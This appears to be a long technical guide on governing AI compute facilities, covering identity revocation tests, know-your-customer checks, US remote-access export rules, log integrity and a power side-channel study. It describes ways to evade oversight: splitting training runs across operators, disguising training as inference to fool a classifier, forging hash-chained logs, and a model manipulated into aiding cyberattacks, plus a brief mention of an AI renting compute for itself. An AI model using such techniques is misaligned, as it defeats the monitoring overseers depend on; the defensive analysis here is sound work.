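The problem in the third row gets worse as more facilities rely on the same service. *FAIR-Compute* (2026) reports that the platform linking Europe's EuroHPC supercomputers also uses MyAccessID. A MyAccessID outage could therefore lock researchers out of British and continental machines on the same day. An operator should keep a few emergency accounts that don't depend on any outside service, store their keys in a safe, and set an alarm to go off whenever one of the accounts is used.

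One group the owner needs to cut off in a takeover is intruders who come in through the normal login system. At Isambard, according to Williams (2025), users are authenticated entirely off-site and authorised locally. Their home organisations can therefore stop vouching for them even if the owner has lost control of the building, and existing certificates expire within 12 hours. With local accounts, the owner would have to reach the captured machine to remove anyone.

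Federation does little against the second group, the captors themselves. A captor who controls the access lists can add its own people, who may well have genuine university logins. One who controls the hosts can ignore the certificate authority and create local accounts. Closing the normal login route would then lock out the rightful users while the captor keeps working. The owner can still protect other sites, because a captured cluster that holds no home passwords gives the captor much less to use elsewhere.

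This makes it important to decide in advance who controls the external switch. Someone outside the site should be able to use it without asking the site's management, who may be under pressure or locked out. Because the switch is itself a target, at least two people should have to approve its use.

Countries are also starting to manage several machines together. *AIRRPORT* (Alam, 2026) describes a common system for managing users and projects across the UK's AI research machines. Such a system could let an operator remove a person from several machines in one step, but anyone who seized it would control access to all of them.

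### Testing whether access really ends

The most useful test measures how long it takes to revoke a user's access everywhere. The operator should create a test user with an open SSH session, a web notebook, a running job, a job in the queue and an account on a second machine. The test should also cover any service the user can reach without logging in to the cluster. *Design and Operation of a Federated GPU Cluster for Digital Humanities* (2026) describes an Austrian facility that serves AI models over the web to programs that don't log in to the cluster, so closing a login there might not stop those programs.

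The home university then closes the test user's account, and the operator records when each type of access stops working. The revocation time is the longest of these times, not the average. If new logins fail after 12 hours but a queued job still starts three days later, revocation takes more than three days. The operator should repeat the test by removing the user from the project, and again by using the external switch.

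Several other tests cover the failures described above:

1. Copy a test user's key and certificate to another computer. They should stop working when the certificate expires, and the operator should see how long an open session survives.
2. Set up a test identity provider and have it vouch for a user who belongs to a different one. The login must fail. This checks for the kind of mistake behind the Entra flaw.
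3. Block every user from one university, including those already logged in, and time it.
4. Disconnect the outside identity service for a day. Running jobs should continue, and the emergency accounts should work and set off their alarm.
5. Log in with each administrator role and try to use another role's powers.
6. Look for shared accounts, since an operator can't cut off one person without cutting off everyone who uses the same login. A shared credential also figured in the July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's research systems into Hugging Face.
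7. Send a practice warning to the security contacts at every home organisation, at night, and count how many reply within an hour. Davenport reports that ARCHER heard of the 2020 attack only because the German centre at Jülich told its supplier, whose German office told its British one.

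## Checking who customers are and what they compute

A login can show that someone works for a university or company, but not who owns the company or what the person plans to do with the chips. Commercial operators may know even less, since a new customer can sign up with little more than an e-mail address and a way to pay. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, noted that US cloud providers had no duty to verify who their customers were before giving them access to advanced AI chips. They proposed know-your-customer (KYC) checks modelled on those that banks carry out.

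### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The United States bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies have rented the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this to an October 2023 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency. The rule restricted chip exports "for an entity" headquartered in China but did not expressly cover renting. Data centres in neighbouring countries grew to meet the demand.

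In 2025 the Shanghai start-up INF Tech reportedly gained access to about 2,300 NVIDIA chips by renting servers in Indonesia, under a contract worth up to $100 million. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's findings, adds that the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. A supplier might therefore have learned who the chips were for by asking before it shipped them.

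Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese companies, and US authorities suspect that it also diverted chips to China. According to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Singapore has investigated whether servers declared for Malaysia went on to another country. These remain allegations. An inspector could check for diversion by counting the chips in a rack, but would need a different check to find out who is renting them.

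### Stolen accounts and forbidden uses

A thief who steals a customer's password or access key avoids the identity check because the customer has already passed it. AWS reported in December 2025 that intruders with stolen credentials had cryptocurrency miners running within ten minutes of getting in. In a lawsuit that became public in January 2025, Microsoft accused a group of collecting its customers' keys to hosted OpenAI models and reselling access along with instructions for making images that Microsoft's terms forbid.

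Checking customers more carefully when they sign up would not have stopped either group. The operator needs a second factor at login, a default spending limit, and an alert when an account suddenly rents chips in a region it has never used. The amounts of computation are also far too small to be caught by rules aimed at large training runs. Eight stolen H100s running for a weekend deliver about 5.5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run.

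Other customers use their own accounts for something the terms forbid. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations, after persuading the model that it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's answers, can also break the terms. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* on a US bill that would have NIST address foreign distillation campaigns. The company that serves the model has the best chance of noticing such misuse because it handles the requests, while a company that just rents out the servers can see only that the chips are busy.

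### How the checks would work

Egan and Heim's proposal covers customers who use enough computing to train a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. An operator would proceed roughly as follows:

1. Verify the company's registration, address and directors against government registers. Identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of it or exercises substantial control.
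2. Ask what the computing is for and, if the customer will sublet any of it, who the next customer is.
3. Compare the order with a threshold, set in FLOP by the government and revised as training methods improve.
4. Keep a running total, converted from the chip-hours on the customer's bills, and begin the fuller check before the customer crosses the threshold.
5. Report customers that match a high-risk profile, such as a name on a government list, unclear funding, or an order much bigger than current frontier models need.
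6. Refuse or cut off customers that the rules exclude, and keep a record of the decision.

Checking ownership takes some judgement. If five people each own 20% of a company, they all fall below the ownership threshold, so the operator also has to ask who controls the company. Checking that the customer is a real legal entity could also stop an AI system from renting computing for itself, as Egan and Heim mention in a footnote.

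*Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and colleagues, gives operators four roles. As securers, they protect customers' models and data; as record keepers, they give governments a view of large-scale AI work; as verifiers, they check what customers tell regulators; and as enforcers, they act against those who break the rules. Securing and verifying conflict. An operator that encrypts a customer's memory so that its own staff can't read it protects the customer well but loses its most direct way to verify the customer's claims.

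The main advantage of renting out chips over selling them is that an operator can end a rental at any time, whereas a government can't recall a chip after export. How fast the operator should act depends on what it suspects. It should cut off a stolen account at once. If it only doubts a customer's stated purpose, it can refuse new jobs and let the current job save its work while someone asks questions, because a mistaken shutdown could waste weeks of training.

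Banks' experience suggests that the rules will achieve little without enforcement. US regulators did not enforce reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reports rose sharply, but so did customers' attempts to avoid them.

Egan and Heim accept that their scheme misses dangerous models that need little computing, including some specialised models for chemistry and biology. Lowering the threshold enough to catch those would produce thousands of ordinary reports, making the useful ones hard to find.

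### US law up to December 2026

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later, and President Trump then revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement.

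The outgoing administration had meanwhile issued a broader rule on the worldwide spread of AI chips, BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*. Under the rule, exporters were to treat it as a warning sign if they were about to provide certain Chinese customers with computing to train advanced models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled chips as it does exports. Three days later a rule in the Federal Register (2026) made customer checks a condition of some chip sales to China, to stop the buyers from passing on access to unauthorised parties. A milder bill followed in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce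 Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the news agency IANS.

BIS issued its new rule on remote access before the Senate acted. The rule came into force on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), with public comments open until 19 January 2027. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to issue the rule.

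An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives restricted companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Restricted companies are those headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would be about three times the limit even if each were no faster than an H100.

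The rule affects operators in several ways:

- Access through an intermediary counts, so an operator must ask a reseller who its customers are.
- Chips that are already installed can come under the rule if their use changes. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) warns exporters not to limit their checks to the day of sale.
- If a data centre can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, an exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. An operator without good customer files may therefore be unable to buy chips.
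- Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence, which runs to 17 February 2027.
- Computing used only for a commercial recommendation system, such as an online shop's product suggestions, doesn't need a licence if the exporter reports it.

The legal basis is shaky. BIS had long advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the agency supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS now also says that its 2023 rule already covered some rentals, particularly where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable". An operator that rented to Chinese companies in good faith in 2024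 may disagree with BIS about whether it broke the law.

NVIDIA has adopted a similar policy and will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*. A large operator could stay below 50% and still exceed the government's limit many times over, so NVIDIA's policy doesn't remove the need to count chips.

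Congress may soon settle the question of authority. The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal in early December 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. But another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against Chinese AI companies' remote use of chips abroad. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century.

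### The EU and Malaysia

The EU's AI Act puts the main duty on the developer. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, wherever it rented the chips. Splitting the work between operators therefore doesn't change the developer's duty. But the Act doesn't require cloud operators to identify the customer or report the training run, so if the developer doesn't come forward, the Commission has to find out by other means.

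Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports. Those figures would help to show whether chips have left the country. If the records list 5,000 GPUs but the site draws enough power for only 3,000, inspectors have a reason to visit. But the figures would look normal if the site rented all 5,000 to a forbidden customer.

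| Jurisdiction | Who must act | What the authorities learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Exporters and data centres | Which restricted companies get large amounts of computing | Small shares at many unconnected sites; hidden owners |
| European Union | Developers of large models | Which models took more than 10^25 FLOP | Developers who stay silent |
| Malaysia (announced) | Data centres | How many chips arrive and how much power they use | Who rents the chips |

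The three approaches would work better together, since each supplies a figure that could expose a false statement under another.

### Splitting a training run between operators

Suppose that a law requires every operator to report customers who use 10^26 FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilisation, using the formula for a cluster's output, a run of this size takes

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 6.9 × 10^7

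or about 69 million H100-hours. If the customer rents equally from five operators, each sees a fifth of the total, 2 × 10^25 FLOP or about 14 million H100-hours. All five follow the law and nobody files a report.

The customer can use the five at once or in turn. Using them at once means sending updates between distant sites, which is likely to slow training. Using them in turn is easier. The customer trains at the first site, saves the unfinished model, copies it to the second and continues training there. The table is based on a run that takes 100 days in total.

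| Arrangement | What each operator sees | Limit of 10^26 FLOP in total | Limit of 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | 28,900 chips for 100 days | Caught | Caught |
| Five at once | 5,800 chips for 100 days | Missed | Caught |
| Five in turn | 28,900 chips for 20 days | Missed | Caught |
| Forty at once | 720 chips for 100 days | Missed | Missed, unless the sites count as linked |

A limit on the number of chips therefore resists this trick much better than a limit on total computation. The US rule also adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work as one system. Forty sites training one model together might well fit that description, but each operator would have to know about the other 39. A chip limit is weaker against a customer who uses fewer chips for longer. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s running all year deliver about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP,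 nearly the EU's threshold, without exceeding the US limit.

Banks face the same problem. US banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their payments across days and accounts, and deliberate splitting eventually became a crime. A similar offence for computing would deter companies with a reputation and assets to lose, but it would be less of a deterrent to a shell company that its owners plan to abandon.

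If the reporting threshold were lowered to 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the customer could avoid it by renting from a sixth operator. It would be better for operators to report every customer above 10^24 FLOP to one authority that adds up the totals. The customer would then need more than 100 operators to stay hidden. But 79 H100s running for a year reach 10^24 FLOP, so the authority would also receive reports on many ordinary companies. It would have to group the reports by owner too, since the customer can set up five companies as easily as it can rent from five operators.

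### What an operator can tell without reading data

An operator can learn a good deal about a customer's plans from their order. A customer who wants thousands of chips in one building, joined by the fastest network, probably plans to train a large model. A service that answers users' requests can run on smaller groups of chips, and its load tends to rise and fall with the users' day. Egan and Heim suggest starting with this kind of information, together with chip-hours, because operators already have it. They add that training and inference can both be computationally intensive, so operators can't always tell them apart this way.

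Power use gives further evidence of what a customer is computing, and the customer's software can't easily fake it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 and made five-second recordings at ten million samples a second. Their 930 recordings of undisguised work covered 25 non-AI tasks and 17 openly available models, each running inference and three kinds of training.

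Training repeats three stages: running data through the model, calculating how much each weight contributed to the error, and updating the weights. Inference has only the first stage. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip briefly draws less power, and this dip makes training recognisable. A classifier sorted power recordings into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, on models it had not seen before.

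The researchers then made 680 more recordings in which they disguised training as inference in four ways. They ran the weight update in pieces, throttled the work, mixed in decoy inference, or combined decoys with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. The table shows how often the classifier still recognised training. The ranges reflect differences between models.

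| Disguise | Classifier trained only on undisguised work | Classifier also trained on the other three disguises |
|---|---|---|
| Update in pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Throttling | 74–92% | 100% |
| Decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA with decoys | 30–74% | 48–88% |

An extra rule that looks for the brief power dip raised the last figure to 98–100%, but the researchers designed that rule specifically for this disguise. The 48–88% is a better guide to how the classifier might do against a trick nobody has thought of yet.

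Disguising the type of work also cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same work would take between 1.4 and 3.3 times as many chip-hours. If that held for a large cluster, the run of 69 million H100-hours would need between 97 million and 226 million. The customer would pay much more, and the operator would report a much larger total.

Even an accurate classifier can raise more false alarms than correct ones when few chips secretly run training. Suppose an operator monitors 10,000 chips, 100 of which secretly run training, and the classifier misjudges 3% of those chips and 3% of the rest. It would raise 97 correct alarms and 297 false ones. An alarm is therefore a good reason to ask a customer for an explanation, but not to cut the customer off. Longer monitoring would help if the errors were random, but the classifier may well mistake the same workload for training every time.

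The study used one chip and models of up to 21 billion parameters, whereas a frontier model trains on thousands of chips. It also assumed an outside inspector and a dishonest operator. The probe therefore had to be independent of the GPU's own sensors, because the operator controls the software that reads them and could make it report false values. An honest operator monitoring its tenants has an easier job, since it owns the power supply and can fit a probe without permission. If several tenants share a chip, though, their power use would mix, and the study did not test that.

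Even a perfect classifier could show only that a customer who claims to run a chatbot is training a model, but not what the model is for. This is a problem for the US exemption for recommendation systems, which depends on what a system is "exclusively used" for. Operators will mostly have to take the customer's word for that, backed by contracts and the risk of prosecution.

### Privacy and competition

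Customers object that an operator could learn their secrets. Egan and Heim reply that a FLOP threshold requires no access to code or data, only to totals that the operator already uses for billing. This is convincing for the totals. Confidential computing doesn't prevent operators from measuring them, since encrypted memory doesn't hide how many chips a customer uses.

The reply is weaker for the rest of the scheme. The files on owners would contain home addresses and identity numbers, which thieves would want, so operators should keep them away from the systems tenants use. Power recordings can also reveal too much. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that recovered models' designs and weights, and users' text, from physical and other side channels. Their own classifier lost little accuracy when they cut the sampling rate 256-fold, to about 39,000 samples a second. An operator should record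 at the lower rate and keep only the classifier's result, although nobody has shown that this prevents the leak.

The objections about competition are harder to answer. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI models, so a rival that explains its plans to them gives away commercial information. If operators shared customer data to catch customers who split their work between them, they could break antitrust law, and Egan and Heim ask the government to publish guidance on this. Operators would avoid most of this problem if they reported to a public authority instead of to each other. Each operator would still have a file on its own customers, which it should keep from its model developers.

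Small operators worry about the cost of these checks. US financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected AI checks to cost far less, because a GPT-4-level threshold would affect only a handful of models and a few rich cloud companies. Their reasoning doesn't apply to the November 2026 rule, because its limit of about 750 H100s is within reach of many rental firms. Each of these firms has to examine its customers' ownership, even if none of them turns out to be Chinese.

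Foreign customers may also go elsewhere. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese access because it would take business from American companies and push China to build its own capacity, where the United States could neither see nor stop the work. Supporters of the new rule answer that Chinese companies should not be able to rent chips they can't legally buy. Both arguments depend on how good the alternatives are. Telepolis reports that Chinese chips are still slower and use more power than NVIDIA's, so restricting rentals works for now but gives Chinese companies a strong reason to close the gap. Operators also have a reason to prefer light rules, since they earn nothing from looking closely at a customer who pays on time.

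## Recording access and keeping the records trustworthy

When a login or a customer check fails, the operator must work out what happened from its access logs, which record who used which resource, when and how. Intruders therefore have a reason to alter these logs, and one intruder in the 2020 attacks on European supercomputers probably brought a tool for doing so.

### What to record at each layer

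A log is useful only if people can use it to answer the questions they have after an incident. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, describes guidance based on this idea from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA warns that a log can be connected and running but still be useless because its entries arrive late, lack detail, have unreliable timestamps or are kept only as summaries.

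| Layer | What to record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Account, identity provider, certificate number, source address, failed attempts | Who got in, and from where? |
| Control plane | Every change to accounts, permissions, workloads and logging settings | Who gave whom access, or moved a workload? |
| Host | Jobs, the account behind each one, administrators' commands | What ran on this machine, and for whom? |
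| Network | Start, end, addresses and volume of each connection | Where did data go, and how much? |
| Storage | Reads, copies and deletions of weights and datasets; requests for keys | What did the intruder take? |
| Physical entry | Door passes, escorts, seal numbers, opened servers | Who could have touched the machine? |

Operators often record changes but not reads, so their records can miss a thief who copies a model without changing anything. The fast network also needs counters in its switches, because RDMA traffic bypasses the host's kernel. No layer should record passwords or keys, since anyone who reads the log could then use them.

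### Tracing one stolen account

Suppose that an alert reports a large transfer from host 17 to an unknown address in the middle of the night. The operator collects these invented records:

| Time | Layer | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 02:11 | Login | Account *silva* obtains certificate 8815 from a foreign network it has never used |
| 02:15 | Host | Host 17 finishes a job for account *mori* |
| 02:19 | Host | Host 17 starts a job for account *silva*, certificate 8815 |
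| 02:26–03:10 | Network | Host 17 sends 600 gigabytes to the unknown address |

The network record identifies only the machine. The host record narrows the user to *silva*, because *mori*'s job had ended 11 minutes before the transfer began. The certificate number then leads to the login record, which shows an unfamiliar network and so suggests stolen credentials. The operator should suspend the account and then phone Silva, who may just be travelling.

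Matching the transfer to a job works only if the clocks agree. If host 17's clock ran ten minutes fast, its log would show one job ending at 02:25 and the next starting at 02:29, so the transfer would seem to begin while no job was running.

### Keeping logs away from whoever controls the machines

An administrator of host 17, or an intruder with the same rights, can edit any log stored there. The main remedy is to copy each entry immediately to a system with different administrators. An intruder can change an entry until it is copied, which allows up to five seconds if the host sends its entries every five seconds and up to a day if it sends them every night.

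The receiving system should use append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones until a set date. The storage's owner may still be able to close the whole account, so another organisation should hold a copy. That copy also helps if the operator itself comes under suspicion.

Isambard-AI combines several of these measures. According to Alam and colleagues, a service on the site gathers logs from the servers, network and storage and forwards them to a security zone in a public cloud, under a different account from the one that handles logins. NCC Group, a commercial security firm, monitors the data around the clock. The university's central IT service, which is separate from the Isambard team, runs the programs that forward logs from the gateway machines and login nodes. Since nobody has administrator rights over everything, an intruder would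 need to compromise at least two groups to erase both the original entries and the copies.

The arrangement protects log entries already sent, but an intruder who controls a login node can still stop the forwarding or send false entries from then on. MITRE ATT&CK's *Disable or Modify Tools* (2026), a page in a public catalogue of attack methods, records that the state hacking group APT29 disabled audit logging on targeted accounts before stealing their e-mail. The page recommends limiting who may change logging settings. The monitoring firm should also raise an alert when a host stops sending entries.

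### A three-entry hash chain

A hash is a short value calculated from data, and it normally changes if the data does. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry affects the hashes of all later entries.

Suppose that a log records how many gigabytes an account copied on three occasions. A toy hash that a reader can check by hand is the remainder after dividing by 997:

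hash = (37 × previous hash + 11 × gigabytes) mod 997

The chain starts from an agreed value of 1.

| Entry | Gigabytes | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 37 × 1 + 11 × 2 = 59 | 59 |
| 2 | 900 | 37 × 59 + 11 × 900 = 12,083 | 119 |
| 3 | 5 | 37 × 119 + 11 × 5 = 4,458 | 470 |

An intruder who changes 900 to 9 leaves a mismatch, because the second hash should now be 288. If they correct that hash too, the third hash should become 741, but the log still has 470. Deleting the second entry also breaks the chain, because the third entry would then need a hash of 244.

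But the intruder can recalculate the hashes so that the chain ends at 741. The forged log is then consistent, and only someone who kept the old final value, 470, elsewhere can expose it. Cutting off the third entry is even easier, because the first two still form a valid chain. The operator therefore has to send the newest hash to an outside custodian regularly. If it does so every ten minutes, an intruder can rewrite at most the last ten minutes of the log undetected.

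Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, which has 2^256 possible results. The toy version has only 997, so an intruder could replace 900 gigabytes with 1,897 and get the same hash.

A chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written, or an action that the system never logged. It also can't restore an entry's original text, so the operator needs the outside copy for that.

### The theft of US officials' e-mail in 2023

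In May 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 began reading email in Microsoft's cloud. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and industry experts. The review describes the group as affiliated with China.

The group had a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's login system uses such keys to sign tokens, so whoever holds one can make a valid token for someone else's account. The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts, and Microsoft had meant to retire it in March 2021. Because of a flaw in how the e-mail service checked tokens, the key also gave access to the mailboxes of companies and governments.

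The intruders got into 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. Their victims included the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

The State Department noticed first because it had paid for a more expensive licence that included MailItemsAccessed, a log of access to mailboxes. Its security team had used the log to write its own alert rules, including one nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to detect programs behaving unusually. Several alerts appeared on 16 June. The activity could have been normal, and Big Yellow Taxi had raised false alarms before, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

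Organisations that paid for the log still had to analyse it. The Board heard that few organisations did this in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult.

The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft first told the department that the theft had taken place on 21 June, but later records showed access from 6 June. Microsoft could switch on extra logging for the future but couldn't supply the department's missing logs, because it had never collected them. British victims had the same gap, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre couldn't verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity.

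Microsoft's own records were also incomplete. It investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, but had no logs that showed how or when it happened. In September 2023 it said publicly that the most probable source was a file left by a software crash. It later found no evidence that any such file had contained the key, but did not correct the statement until March 2024. The start of the attack is also uncertain, because the standard logs went back only 30 days.

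Use of the key became better evidence after Microsoft cancelled it, because Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it and every further use had to come from the intruders. CISA imitated the theft using its own tokens and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in MailItemsAccessed. Other operators can use the same method to test whether a log would catch a particular attack.

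The Board recommended that cloud providers include security logs in their basic service at no extra charge. Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs* reports that Microsoft opened the logs to all US agencies that used its audit service, whatever their licence, and raised the default retention period from 90 to 180 days.

Agencies may lack the capacity to manage the logs available to them. According to Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026), government auditors found in December 2023 that 20 of 23 agencies had missed a deadline for better logging, partly because they lacked staff. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) revised the requirements in May 2026. OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026) also covers systems that third parties run for agencies, so it affects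 commercial operators with government customers.

### Logs that providers lost

On 2 September 2024, a fault in Microsoft's monitoring software began to interrupt the collection of customers' logs, and some of the data was permanently lost. According to Help Net Security, a fix for one bug in the log system had triggered another. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, which was to restart the software periodically.

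The gaps affected sign-in records from Entra and alerts in Sentinel, which customers use to detect intrusions. Business Insider first reported the loss from a notice to customers, which gave 19 September as the end date. Mitiga's *How missing logs impact cloud security* lists gaps in some services that lasted until 3 October. Microsoft told Cybersecurity Dive that it had reversed the faulty change and informed all affected customers, and it attributed the loss to a bug, not an attack. But an intruder active in those weeks may have benefited just as much.

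In a similar failure from February to November 2025, some Entra logins did not reach Defender for Cloud Apps, another Microsoft security product. Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026) notes that Microsoft disclosed the gap in March 2026, more than three months after fixing it. This time the data survived in Entra's own log, so customers could have found the gap themselves by comparing that log with the Defender data.

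In *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, Knowles (2026), of the security company Datadog, examined Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. Knowles found that Copilot Studio failed to log four kinds of administrative action, including removing an agent's login requirement and turning off the record of its conversations. An intruder with editing rights could have opened an agent to the public and turned off its conversation record without leaving a log entry for either step. Microsoft fixed all four gaps in October 2025. When Datadog tested again in November, two of the actions were no longer logged reliably, and Microsoft later said it couldn't reproduce the problem.

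Microsoft's Copilot assistant could open files without leaving proper entries in customers' audit logs. heise online's *AI assistant* reports that Microsoft did not plan to tell customers about the fault, and that a researcher had described it publicly a year earlier. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025) records no specific case of harm.

These cases all involve Microsoft, but that is poor evidence that other providers do better, because many outsiders depend on Microsoft's logs and check them. The cases do suggest that customers shouldn't assume an empty log means nothing happened. A simple safeguard is for every host to send a test entry once a minute. The receiving system should check that it gets 1,440 of them a day from each host, and raise an alarm within minutes if they stop.

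Backups can also fail to preserve access records. On 18 August 2026, staff at Nottingham University Hospitals in England overwrote an old maternity database by mistake. Heaton (2026), in *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence*, explains that the hospitals restored the clinical information but couldn't fully restore the record of who had viewed it over 11 years. They may now be unable to tell whether a particular person opened a particular file.

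### When the log is the prize

Whoever seizes a facility also gets its record of who used it and for what. A hostile government that seized a research supercomputer could learn which scientists worked on a sensitive subject, when they worked and which universities they logged in from. A criminal could use the same record to choose whose account to steal next.

The Storm-0558 investigation shows how much someone can learn from a rented server. The intruders had hosted part of their attack on a server in the United States. The government used a legal order to obtain a copy of its disk from the hosting company, and the copy helped the State Department find another compromised account. Someone who seized shared infrastructure could learn as much about an innocent tenant.

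The simplest protection is to record less. Job names, commands and file names often reveal the purpose of the work, but a project number means little without the list that explains it, which the operator can keep elsewhere. Isambard-AI's forwarding programs send only a limited set of data that the university's security team has agreed to, which makes the outside copy less useful to a thief. However, an investigator may later need something that nobody recorded.

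Encryption can protect the rest if someone outside the facility holds the key to read it:

1. An outside custodian creates a pair of keys. The public key can only lock data, and the private key unlocks it. The facility receives only the public one.
2. Every hour the log server generates a new random key and encrypts the incoming entries with it.
3. The server locks a copy of the hourly key with the public key, stores the locked copy and erases the original at the end of the hour.
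4. An investigator who needs an old entry asks the custodian to unlock that hour's key.

Someone who seizes the system can then read entries from the current hour onward, but not earlier ones. The system can compute the hash chain over the encrypted entries, so an outsider can check that they are complete without reading them.

The main drawback is that the facility's own staff can't search old logs either. If they keep a week of readable logs on site, a captor gets those logs. The monitoring firm also needs readable entries to do its job, so its copy becomes another target. If the custodian loses the private key, the old logs can't be read, so it should keep a spare key elsewhere. A captor may also pressure the custodian, so the custodian should preferably be in a different country from the facility and require two people's approval to unlock anything.

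### How long to keep logs

Intrusions can go unnoticed for a long time. Microsoft suspects, without direct evidence, that Storm-0558's theft of the key was connected to a 2021 break-in. If so, a log kept for one year would have lost the relevant entries by June 2023. Zorz reports that the current US federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and one year of retrievable logs.

Security is a stronger reason than storage to delete old login records, because nobody can steal a deleted record or force the facility to hand it over. A facility that keeps 30 days of readable records instead of a year's worth exposes about 8% as much history to anyone who seizes it. Login records take up little space. If each of 3,800 users generates 1,000 entries of 500 bytes a day, a year of entries takes up about 700 gigabytes, which is less than one large model. Host and network logs can be much bigger.

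A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods. The figures here are suggestions:

| Record | Readable on site | Encrypted, with an outside key |
|---|---|---|
| Logins, administrators' actions, requests for keys | 30 days | 3 years |
| Network volumes, storage reads, door passes | 30 days | 1 year |
| Job names, commands, file names | 7 days | 6 months |

An operator with US government customers would have to lengthen the last row for their systems, and arrange for someone outside to search six months of entries. If the custodian uses a new key pair for each row each month, it can make that row's records for a given month unreadable in every copy and backup by destroying one private key. Deletion should follow a fixed schedule and stop as soon as anyone suspects an intrusion. Otherwise a guilty administrator can destroy evidence and call it a privacy measure.

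### Testing the logs

In the first test, a tester logs in to a host as its administrator and deletes a log entry without warning the people who monitor the host. On another day, the tester stops the forwarding program instead. Each time, the tester records how long it takes for someone outside the site to phone and ask what happened. An alert on a screen doesn't count, because people may see it and not act on it, as in the July 2026 intrusion from OpenAI's research systems into Hugging Face.

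Other tests check the content of the logs and who can read them:

1. Perform every action that the documentation lists as logged, wait 24 hours and look for the entries. Knowles used this method, and her results show why the operator should repeat it after each fix and update.
2. Count one day's logins in the identity provider's log and again in the monitoring system. The totals should match.
3. Change one entry in a copy of the log, then cut the last entry off another copy. The chain should expose the first change, and the custodian's stored hash should expose the second.
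4. Restore a log from backup and ask who opened a certain file on a certain day last year.
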